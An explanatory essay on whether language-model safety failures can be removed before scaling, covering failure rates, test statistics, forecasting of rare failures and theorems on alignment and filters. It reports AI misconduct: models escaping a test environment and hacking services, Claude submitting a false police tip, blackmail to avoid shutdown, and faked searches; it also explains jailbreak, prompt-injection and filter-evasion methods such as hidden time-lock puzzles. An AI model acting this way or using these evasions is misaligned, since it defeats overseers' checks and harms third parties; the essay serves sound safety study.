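# Whether the safety problems of large language models can be fully solved before scaling

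## What would it mean to solve a language model's safety problems before scaling?

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They have well-known faults: people can talk them into helping with harm, text they read can mislead them, they state falsehoods with confidence, and they sometimes take actions nobody asked for. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether developers should get rid of these faults before making models more capable or more widely used. Some of that disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people mean different things by "solve" and "scaling".

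### How a language model gets its behaviour

Training starts with a network whose internal settings, called weights, are random numbers, usually billions of them. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The training algorithm then calculates a penalty, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is about 0.69 if $p$ was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, then moves on to the next piece of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The penalty doesn't measure truth or harm, so the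 network learns to give a high probability to a misconception that appears often enough in the text, just as it does to a fact.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers train it on examples of good answers, reward outputs that human raters prefer, and, for mathematics and code, reward answers that pass a program's checks. They also use refusal training, which rewards the model for declining requests such as one for malware. They alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

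At this point the model still only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers connect it to software that gives it tools such as a browser, a code runner or an email account. The model receives a goal and writes the next step. The software carries out that step and adds the result, such as the contents of a web page, to the model's input, and the process repeats. The user's request and the contents of the web page reach the model as one stream of text, which matters a great deal for security.

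A language model's behaviour comes from weights that an algorithm adjusted to fit examples, not from rules that a programmer coded, such as "never give out a wrong phone number". An engineer who finds a mistake in tax software can trace it to a line of code and change it, but researchers still understand a model's weights poorly. Developers do give models written rules, but a model processes these as text, and its tendency to follow them is also learned from examples. Developers therefore usually correct a bad behaviour with further training, which changes how likely the behaviour is in cases like the training examples and, they hope, in others. They can also add safeguards around the model, such as a classifier, which is a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and can block them.

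### Four kinds of failure

In deliberate misuse, the user intends harm. For example, someone might ask a chatbot to write a text message that looks as if it came from a bank, hoping to get a neighbour's password. Developers train models to refuse such requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply despite this training.

In prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user. For example, an assistant summarising a user's email might read a message that tells it to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger. If the assistant obeys, it has treated text it was supposed to summarise as an instruction. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (2026), a review of risks in health systems, defines the problem in much the same way, as a model treating an attacker's input as instructions rather than data.

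A hallucination is a falsehood that a model presents as fact. It can occur without an attacker, when an ordinary user asks an ordinary question. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots to members of the British public and read some of the resulting conversations. In one, the chatbot recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and "Triple Zero", Australia's emergency line.

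Models can also take actions that nobody authorised. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in the tip form, falsely indicating that it might have information about the case, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

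These failures are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, sorts risks partly by who has the bad intent. In misuse, the user intends harm. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and in a mistake it causes harm without knowing. The boundaries are blurry. Whether Claude "knew" that the police tip was false and unwanted, for example, depends on what knowing amounts to in a neural network, and the paper uses a deliberately broad sense of the word to get round this difficulty. Whichever label applies, Claude did something on a real website that its developer had not intended.

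### Two kinds of scaling

Scaling up training means making a model more capable by using more computing power or data, or by training it for longer. Scaling up deployment means giving a model to more users or letting it do more without supervision. A company can do either without the other.

OpenAI slowed training in the summer of 2026, after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. It stopped reinforcement learning (the reward-based part of training) on its newest models for two weeks, and on August 18 it was still holding back its largest planned run, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In April, Anthropic had limited the release of a model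 it had already trained. Its staff were using Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, heavily for coding and generating data, but Anthropic offered it only to certain customers.

"Before scaling" therefore sets two deadlines. Before a deployment scale-up, the model already exists, so testers can measure how often it fails. The developer can then decide whether to add another million users or give the model access to email. If things go badly, the developer can usually withdraw the model, unless it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights and run it.

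Before a training scale-up, the new model does not exist, so evidence about its safety has to come from weaker predecessors and from checks during the run. How useful that evidence is depends on whether capabilities rise smoothly. Shah and colleagues assume that they roughly do, and say that their plan to test as they go relies on this assumption. A model can also cause harm before its release. The Hugging Face break-in and the false police tip both happened during testing. OpenAI says the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

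### Four standards of "solved"

People who say that a safety problem is solved, or never will be, may have any of these in mind:

1. No failure is possible. Whatever anyone types or plants in a document, the model never does the forbidden thing.
2. Someone has proved the system safe under stated assumptions.
3. The failure rate, meaning the share of uses in which the model does something it should not, is below an agreed limit.
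4. Failures still occur, but people or software catch and repair them in time.

A model that refuses every request would meet the first standard perfectly, so we should also ask whether a system that meets any of the four is still useful. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines a solution as avoiding loss of control while also securing the main benefits of the technology. Carlsmith is writing about superintelligent AI, but the point also applies to chatbots.

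Even a valid proof of safety may not protect against an attacker who breaks one of its assumptions. Shah and colleagues considered approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees but doubted that these would be ready in time, so they mostly chose methods that developers can test and apply now. They hope to assemble a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe. It might rest on tests showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability, or on a red team (testers who try to make the system fail) finding the safeguards hard to beat. Such evidence supports the third standard, but it is much weaker than a mathematical proof.

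The third standard is probably closest to what most people mean by "safe", but it leaves a lot unspecified. The GPT-4-era forum post *Is behavioral safety "solved" in non-adversarial conditions?* counted bad behaviour as solved if a typical user acting in good faith met it "vanishingly rarely", or if developers could easily patch it. The writer first answered yes, then changed the answer to no after a commenter brought up hallucinations. Another commenter asked whether a problem would still count as unsolved if one use in ten billion put a speck of dust in somebody's eye. As that example shows, a limit has to cover how bad a failure is as well as how often it happens, and regulators in other industries have numbers for this. A limit also has to specify which users it covers, because a rate measured on well-meaning users is a poor guide to what happens with an attacker who will search for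 the one input in a million that works.

The fourth standard depends on what "in time" means. The monitoring that OpenAI described in August aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are supposed to pause the activity if they can't. By contrast, Anthropic told Philadelphia police about the tip the model had sent them on October 7, more than eleven weeks after it was sent. The tip hadn't wasted any detective's time, but only because it had been marked as spam at the police's end.

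Some writers object to talk of "solving" alignment at all. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* compares expecting a solution to alignment to expecting a single paper to deliver geopolitical stability. This objection seems fair against anyone who hopes to meet the first standard once and for all, but it is much weaker against the third and fourth, which have to be maintained and can lapse. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that one family of misbehaviour, which included blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, had dropped to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Leike still would not call alignment solved, because developers can read and understand what today's models do but may not be able to do so with superhuman ones. Six months later Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same generation, sent its tip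 to the police. That doesn't contradict Leike's figure, which concerned other behaviour, but it shows that a rate near zero may cover only a narrow range of behaviour.

### One medical adviser, several verdicts

More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). Has anyone solved the safety problems of a chatbot that gives medical advice?

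If solving a language model's safety problems means making every failure impossible, they clearly can't be fully solved before scaling, and one conversation is enough to show this. Two participants in the study by Bean and colleagues sent very similar messages describing a bleed around the brain. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. The study used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old models. Newer models do better but still make errors. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that the share of health answers with a flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months, which leaves 29% of the earlier share.

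Proof looks hopeless for medical advice in general, since nobody has a formal definition of good advice and patients leave out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined closely, the first message gave only part of the relevant information. Proof is more promising for a single, well-defined harm. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated attacks on commercial models and succeeded in 94.4% of trials. Their most dangerous scenarios involved drugs such as thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects. A developer could add an ordinary program that blocks any message naming a drug on a fixed list whenever the patient is recorded as pregnant. An engineer could then prove that no listed name gets through, assuming that the record is right and the list includes every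 name and spelling. The system would meet the second standard for that one harm, but it would be as vulnerable as before to attacks on its other advice.

Whether the chatbot meets a limit on its failure rate depends on who measures it and how. OpenAI had physicians answer representative health questions with unlimited time and internet access, and a separate panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher. GPT-5.5 Instant therefore passes if the limit is "no worse than a doctor's written reply". But *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 20 general models and four clinical tools on specialist consultations, and found that following their advice could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, mostly because the advice left something out. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reported that OpenAI's health product rated 52% of emergencies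 as less urgent than they were.

That last figure turns out to be delicate. It comes from 64 responses to just four case descriptions, each in 16 variants, as Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, pointed out. They gave the basic version of the same four cases to six other models:

| How the models received and answered the cases | Emergencies rated too low |
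|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt, answer by letter | 17% |
| Patient-style message, answer in free text | 50% |
| Patient-style message, answer by letter | 21% |

With a limit of 25%, the same models would pass in two formats and fail in the third. All the free-text "failures" were advice to see a doctor the same day, which counted as less than an emergency under the scoring. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so the original result may still hold for that product. But a rule that sets a maximum failure rate also has to specify the test.

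Limiting a model's errors is a different requirement from limiting the errors of people who use it. In the study by Bean and colleagues, models working alone named a relevant medical condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group who mostly relied on web searches and their own knowledge.

Whether failures are caught in time depends on where the model is used. A nurse who reads every draft before it goes out has a decent chance of noticing the advice about the dark room. A person alone at night with a bleeding brain has no such check. OpenAI can monitor its traffic and improve the answer the next patient gets, but that comes too late for this one. Removing the nurse scales up the deployment, and it can turn a pass into a fail without anyone changing the model's weights.

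Whether developers can remove these failures, and by which standard, is a separate question from whether they must do so before they train a more capable model or give an existing one more users and more freedom. Leike thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable and expects safeguards to evolve step by step alongside the models. Someone equally hopeful might prefer to stop and finish the work, as the signatories of a 2023 open letter wanted when they called for a six-month pause. Someone who is sure that some failures will always remain still has to decide whether to halt or to get better at catching them.

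## How many failures remain when a model serves a billion people?

A tiny failure rate can still mean a lot of failures if a model answers enough requests. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives the company's audience as 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose that each of them sends 20 requests a week and that the model fails once in every ten million requests. Then the number of failures each week is

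$$1{,}200{,}000{,}000 \times 20 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} = 2{,}400.$$

The number of users comes from OpenAI, but the 20 requests per person and the failure rate are assumptions. The expected number of failures is proportional to both, so 100 requests per person would give 12,000 failures. To expect less than one failure a week with 20 requests per person, OpenAI would need a failure rate below one in 24 billion.

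One in ten million is also an optimistic assumption. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, reported how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 misbehaved in real ChatGPT conversations. Their automated graders flagged forbidden self-harm content in 3.7 of every 100,000 responses, and forbidden sexual content in about 110. The self-harm rate is 370 times the assumed one, and at 24 billion requests a week it would produce almost 900,000 flagged responses. The sample covered one older model and left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attachments, so this figure is not an estimate of what happens on ChatGPT today. A flagged response also didn't necessarily hurt anyone.

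The number of failures is the failure rate times the volume of use, so a company that doubles its users has to halve the rate to keep the number of failures the same.

### How many clean tests it takes

Suppose a tester wants to show that a model's failure rate really is below one in ten million. The tester runs $n$ independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is

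$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tests drops to 5% when $pn$ is about 3, because $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$. If the true failure rate $p$ were higher than $3/n$, the tester would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. So $3/n$ is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean tests, the bound is 1%. Lowering it to one in ten million takes 30 million clean tests.

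Safety tests are usually far smaller than that. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, or 72 million failures a week across 24 billion requests. The true number may be far lower, but the test can't show whether it is.

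Thirty million tests are enough only if none of them turns up a failure. If one does, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and the tester needs 47 million tests instead. Every output also has to be graded, and if the grader misses half of the failures, the tester needs twice as many tests for the same bound.

### Failures come in clusters

The rule of three requires independent tests, drawn from the same mix of requests that users will send. Neither condition holds for real tests.

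A model's failures are not independent of one another, since models tend to get particular questions wrong repeatedly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants. From six answers to each question, the researchers estimated how often a model would be right on a single try and how often it would be right on all 16 tries at a family, with four tries per question. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure.

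The third column of the table below shows what the stricter score would be if the answers were independent, which is the single-try accuracy raised to the 16th power.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right 16 times out of 16, if independent | Right 16 times out of 16, as estimated from the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
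| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

Small differences in single-try accuracy grow when a model has to be right every time. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points when all sixteen tries must be right. But all four models do much better than they would if their errors were independent, because the errors are concentrated on certain questions and are rare on the rest. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

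These questions are hard to predict. A model that failed one question in a family usually did fine on its close variants. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant had 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three had 11 in total. A tester who runs 1,000 questions 30,000 times each therefore learns about only 1,000 questions from 30 million tests.

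The error rates are a poor guide to everyday use because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, and nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. People working alone and without tools also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original versions right, and nobody tested whether the same people would be right 16 times in a row.

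### Tests that resemble real use

Testers often write or select prompts for their difficulty, so a model's failure rate on a test can be far from its rate in use. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently. To try to avoid both problems, Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Automated graders counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. The researchers used the resulting rates as forecasts and compared them with the rates in real traffic after the model's release.

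The forecasts for three models were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, the researchers revised their forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the results. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attributed most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

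A simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, did about as well on average. The simulation was more useful for misbehaviours whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, and it correctly predicted the direction of those changes 84% of the time. Rates also drifted while a single model was in use, often by more than they differed between successive models. A rate that a developer measures in March may therefore not hold in June, even if the model's weights haven't changed.

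The method is much weaker on rare failures. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers audited about 700,000 real responses for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed that they would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times. If so, no new kind occurs in more than about 0.003% of responses, or one in 35,000. At 24 billion requests a week, a failure just below that rate would happen nearly 700,000 times a week. Williams and colleagues warn that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. By the formula above, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

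### Failures that someone looks for

Chance is only one way to run into a rare failure, since a person who wants one can keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $k = 1{,}000$, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 63%. With 3,000 attempts it is 95%, which is the rule of three applied to an attacker. A model that refuses a harmful request 999 times out of 1,000 looks safe to anyone who asks once, but a script that repeats the request thousands of times will probably get an answer. The same arithmetic applies without an attacker. An agent that gets each of 1,000 steps right with probability 0.999 has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake.

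In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 plainly worded harmful requests, without jailbreaks. On a single try, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 tries at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

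Some of that rise could come from the automated judge's mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would mark about 63% of the requests as failures. Its error rate on Olmo's answers must have been lower than that, since Olmo's score was only 17.9%, but errors could account for some of the smaller increases. The models are also small and far behind the current frontier, so the percentages may not apply to ChatGPT or Claude.

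Someone seeking a harmful answer can do better by rewording a request than by repeating it. Angell and colleagues had another model produce 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, and found that rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability for the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective rewording. A 95% chance of success would take around three million tries with the original wording, but only 15 with that rewording.

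An average failure rate can be misleading about misuse. Two models could each fail once in ten million requests, the first with the same small chance of failing on every request, and the second only on one rare request, where it always fails. Both would produce 2,400 failures a week among ordinary users. An attacker would need millions of tries to make the first model fail, but only one to make the second fail after finding the right request. A company can limit tries by banning accounts that keep probing, but it can't do this for an open-weight model running on somebody else's computer.

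### Forecasting from the worst test queries

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, looked for a way to predict failures that are too rare to show up in a test. They use each query's "elicitation probability", the probability that it produces the bad behaviour. A query that never produces the behaviour during testing may still have a probability of one in a million, which researchers can sometimes calculate directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each token. The forecast is based on how quickly the highest elicitation probability rises as the number of queries grows.

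As an invented example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. If it keeps shrinking by that factor with every tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will have an exponent of about 2.7, or one success in 460 tries. The worst of 100,000 will have an exponent of about 1.8, or one in 60. The tester can therefore predict queries far more dangerous than any seen in testing.

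The actual method fits a straight line to the ten riskiest queries in the test, using the relationship

$$-\log\bigl(-\log p_{\max}(n)\bigr) \approx a \log n + b,$$

where $p_{\max}(n)$ is the elicitation probability of the worst of $n$ queries, and $a$ and $b$ come from the fit. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. The theory makes a straight line plausible here but doesn't guarantee one.

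To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured how likely several 2024 Claude models were to give a particular harmful sentence in reply. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, the share was 72%. The average error was still a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low and therefore understated the risk. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the queries instead of the worst ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

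A fixed sentence is convenient to measure, but an attacker doesn't need any particular wording. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers therefore sampled full answers and checked them for a key ingredient or step. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues tested this kind of extrapolation over at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to 24 billion requests takes more than seven. They think their method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation, which seems optimistic for a line through ten points. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, although ordinary users change what they ask for as models improve. Unlike real attackers, their simulated attackers didn't learn from failed attempts.

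Angell and colleagues later reduced the number of samples needed to estimate small probabilities. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more readily, then discounted each harmful answer according to how much the alteration had raised its probability. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, though only with access to the model's weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated the probability of severe resource consumption in 12 models, and found that it varied substantially with both the model and the mix of prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes the model so that its worst failures can be forecast accurately. This doesn't necessarily make the model safer, but it would give the developer a better idea of what they were releasing.

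### What a developer can know before release

Testing before release can help a developer find the common failures, tell whether a new model is worse than the last one on known problems, and forecast many failure rates to within a factor of about five. It can also prove that a failure is possible, since one example is enough. For example, Williams and colleagues found that a simulated deployment would have exposed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1, the first model to do it, reached the public.

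No test of realistic size can give the developer good evidence that a failure occurs less than once in ten million uses. Most of the evidence about failures that rare has to come from actual use. On the assumptions at the start of this section, ChatGPT handles 30 million requests in about 13 minutes. If OpenAI gave a new model to one user in a thousand, it would collect 30 million requests in about nine days. These would be real requests, but only from the people in the trial during those nine days. If the true failure rate were one in ten million, about three of the 30 million requests would go wrong, and OpenAI would have to notice them.

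This makes a gradual release a sensible way to learn about failures that a company can tolerate a few times, but a terrible way to learn about one that helps somebody make a biological weapon. For that, a developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on counting failures, such as a demonstration that the model lacks the necessary knowledge. A gradual release also can't help before a training scale-up, because there is no new model to release yet.

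Counting failures in tests cannot show that a failure is impossible, because the upper bound on the failure rate, $3/n$, shrinks with more tests but never reaches zero. A claim of zero failures therefore requires a proof.

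## Can it be proved that some failures cannot be removed?

Several researchers have tried to prove that no developer can eliminate all of a language model's failures. Most of their theorems are correct, but each depends on assumptions about the model, the attacker or the safeguard, and people often draw broader conclusions than the proofs support.

### Raising the odds one sentence at a time

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved ($P_-$) and one well behaved ($P_+$):

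$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad source before any prompt. Each sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and a model is well aligned if its average score is close to +1.

A prompt changes the weights. If it consists of sentences that the bad source would be much more likely to produce than the good one, the bad source gains weight in whatever comes next, just as a text that opens like a recipe will probably continue like one. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the bad source after a prompt $s$ are

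$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

Suppose that each sentence of the prompt adds $\beta$ to the logarithm of the second fraction. After $n$ sentences, the logarithm of the odds is then

$$\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \beta n.$$

The unit of $\beta$ is the nat, and a gain of one nat multiplies the odds by $e$, or about 2.7.

For example, suppose the bad source starts at odds of one in a million and each sentence adds 0.5 nats to the log-odds. The natural logarithm of the starting odds is −13.8, and $13.8 / 0.5 \approx 27.6$, so the bad source becomes more likely than not after 28 sentences. After 40 sentences it has 99.8% of the weight. If the developer trains the model further and cuts the starting odds a thousandfold, to one in a billion, the attacker needs 42 sentences, only 14 more than before.

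The full theorem gives a prompt length that is enough to bring the model's average score within $\epsilon$ of the worst behaviour guaranteed from the bad source:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, this comes to about 35 sentences in the example. Some common defences only lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. If the developer samples 100 replies and releases the best-behaved one, the attacker needs about nine more sentences.

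Real models can start to misbehave much sooner. Wolf and colleagues estimated that a sentence adds between 5 and 20 nats for behaviours such as disagreeableness, and Llama 2 13B, a chat model from 2023, became disagreeable after about three sentences. Nobody can extract the "bad source" from a model, so they substituted a copy they had trained to behave badly.

They describe the theorem as covering any behaviour that a model has some probability of showing, but it also requires the bad source to stay bad after every possible prompt and to remain distinguishable from the good one. The earlier model with the same one-in-ten-million chance of failing on every request is a counterexample, since no prompt can raise that chance. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because it can't be written as a fixed mixture that includes a consistently bad source. Such a source, with a fixed weight, would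 keep the probability of a long run of failures from shrinking towards zero, as it does in this model. Chatbots respond strongly to context, so assuming a consistently bad source is reasonable for tone and personality, but it is less clearly right for an isolated slip such as a wrong drug dose. The theorem also concerns how a model behaves, not what it knows, so a prompt that makes a model talk like a criminal chemist doesn't teach it any chemistry.

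### Ways out of the odds argument

If $\alpha$ is exactly zero, no prompt can raise the odds. Ordinary safety training doesn't achieve this, for a reason that Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, set out. Many training methods in effect multiply the probability of each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ by a factor that depends on its reward $r$:

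$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda r(x,y)}.$$

An exponential is always positive, and multiplying a positive probability by it gives another positive number, so any reply that was possible before training is still possible afterwards. This is what "support-preserving" alignment means here, and the first theorem is a rigorous version of this argument.

A positive number can still be very small, though. Suppose that 1% of the replies to some request are harmful, and that training gives these replies an exponent of −20 and all others an exponent of zero. The harmful share falls to about one in 48 billion. That is below one in 24 billion, the rate at which ChatGPT would average one failure a week on the earlier assumptions. The theorem applies equally to this model and to one that fails every day. The main concern is that an attacker can choose a different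 $x$.

A developer can reduce the rate of these failures to exactly zero by letting the system choose only from a list of approved replies, but the system is then hardly a language model.

Limiting the length of prompts also works in principle. In the example with 0.5 nats per sentence, a limit of 20 sentences would leave the bad source with about 2% of the weight. But the limit would have to be about two sentences to stop the attack on Llama, and people want models that can read whole documents.

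Finally, the theorem is about a model on its own. A classifier that reads the prompt first could block one containing dozens of obviously malicious sentences before it reached the model. Other theorems deal with what such filters can do.

### Filters that judge meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes syntactic filters, which check for patterns such as words on a list, from semantic filters, which check what a text means, for instance whether it explains how to commit tax fraud. Its main theorem is about semantic filters that see only the model's output.

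The argument makes two assumptions. The first is that the model can rewrite its output in any code the user specifies. The second is that if a text is forbidden, an encoded version must also be forbidden for any user who can decode it, since that user ends up with the same information.

The proof starts with a filter that allows some texts, such as "The weather is mild today", and forbids others, such as instructions for tax fraud. Some code turns the instructions into the sentence about the weather. The filter can't determine whether the user has this code, so the sentence might be the instructions in coded form, and by the second assumption the filter has to forbid it. The same argument applies to every allowed text, so a perfect filter must allow everything or forbid everything.

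This proof doesn't assume that any computation is difficult, so no advance in algorithms can undermine it. But it treats a text as forbidden if it could conceivably be a coded message, which is a very demanding standard. A user with a codebook that turns one sentence about the weather into a full set of instructions is also an odd threat to worry about, because the codebook would already have to contain the instructions. Glukhov and colleagues accept that a realistic attacker would need a general-purpose code such as encryption. The output might then look like gibberish, which a filter could block, though this would also prevent some legitimate uses. They also say that the theorem doesn't cover filters that check the user's request together with the reply.

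Their other argument, which is harder to rebut, is that a user can ask for several harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful. No filter that looks at one conversation at a time can prevent this. In the extreme case, a system that can give just two different answers can leak any text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 answers. A company would have a good chance of noticing that, and Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, with measures such as monitoring users and controlling what they can access. The user must also know how the pieces fit together, which may be most of the difficulty in a really dangerous project.

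### Filters that run out of time

Filters have to use much less computing power than the models they protect. If a company ran a second, equally powerful model just to check prompts, it might as well use that model to answer them. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem based on this difference in computing power. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic puzzle that anyone can solve, but only by working on it for a set amount of time.

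In the standard version, the solver starts with a number $r$, squares it $t$ times in a row, and gives the remainder after division by $n$, the product of two secret primes. For example, take $n = 77$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$. Without the primes, the solver has to do ten squarings in a row, keeping only the remainder each time (4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and so on), and ends at 16. The person who set the puzzle knows that $77 = 7 \times 11$ and can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. By Euler's theorem, the setter can replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by $(7-1)(11-1) = 60$, which is 4, and then calculate $2^4 = 16$. With primes hundreds of digits long and billions of squarings, the setter still finishes almost at once. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help.

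In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key, and hides the result inside a prompt that looks innocent. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, so it recovers the request and carries it out. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one. It must either let the prompt through or block innocent prompts as well.

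Ball and colleagues also proved stronger versions. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or if the model has a public encryption key, no filter that runs in polynomial time can detect the harmful prompts. A filter runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A similar limit applies to filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them.

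All of these theorems have the form "there is a model for which no such filter works". That model searches its prompts for hidden puzzles, solves them and follows whatever instructions it finds inside. Nobody trains a chatbot to do this on purpose. Ball and colleagues call the behaviour contrived, but add that weaknesses which looked contrived have led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. That is a good reason to be cautious with a model that somebody else trained and may have tampered with. It doesn't justify their conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, because that would require a theorem about every model, or at least about the ones people use.

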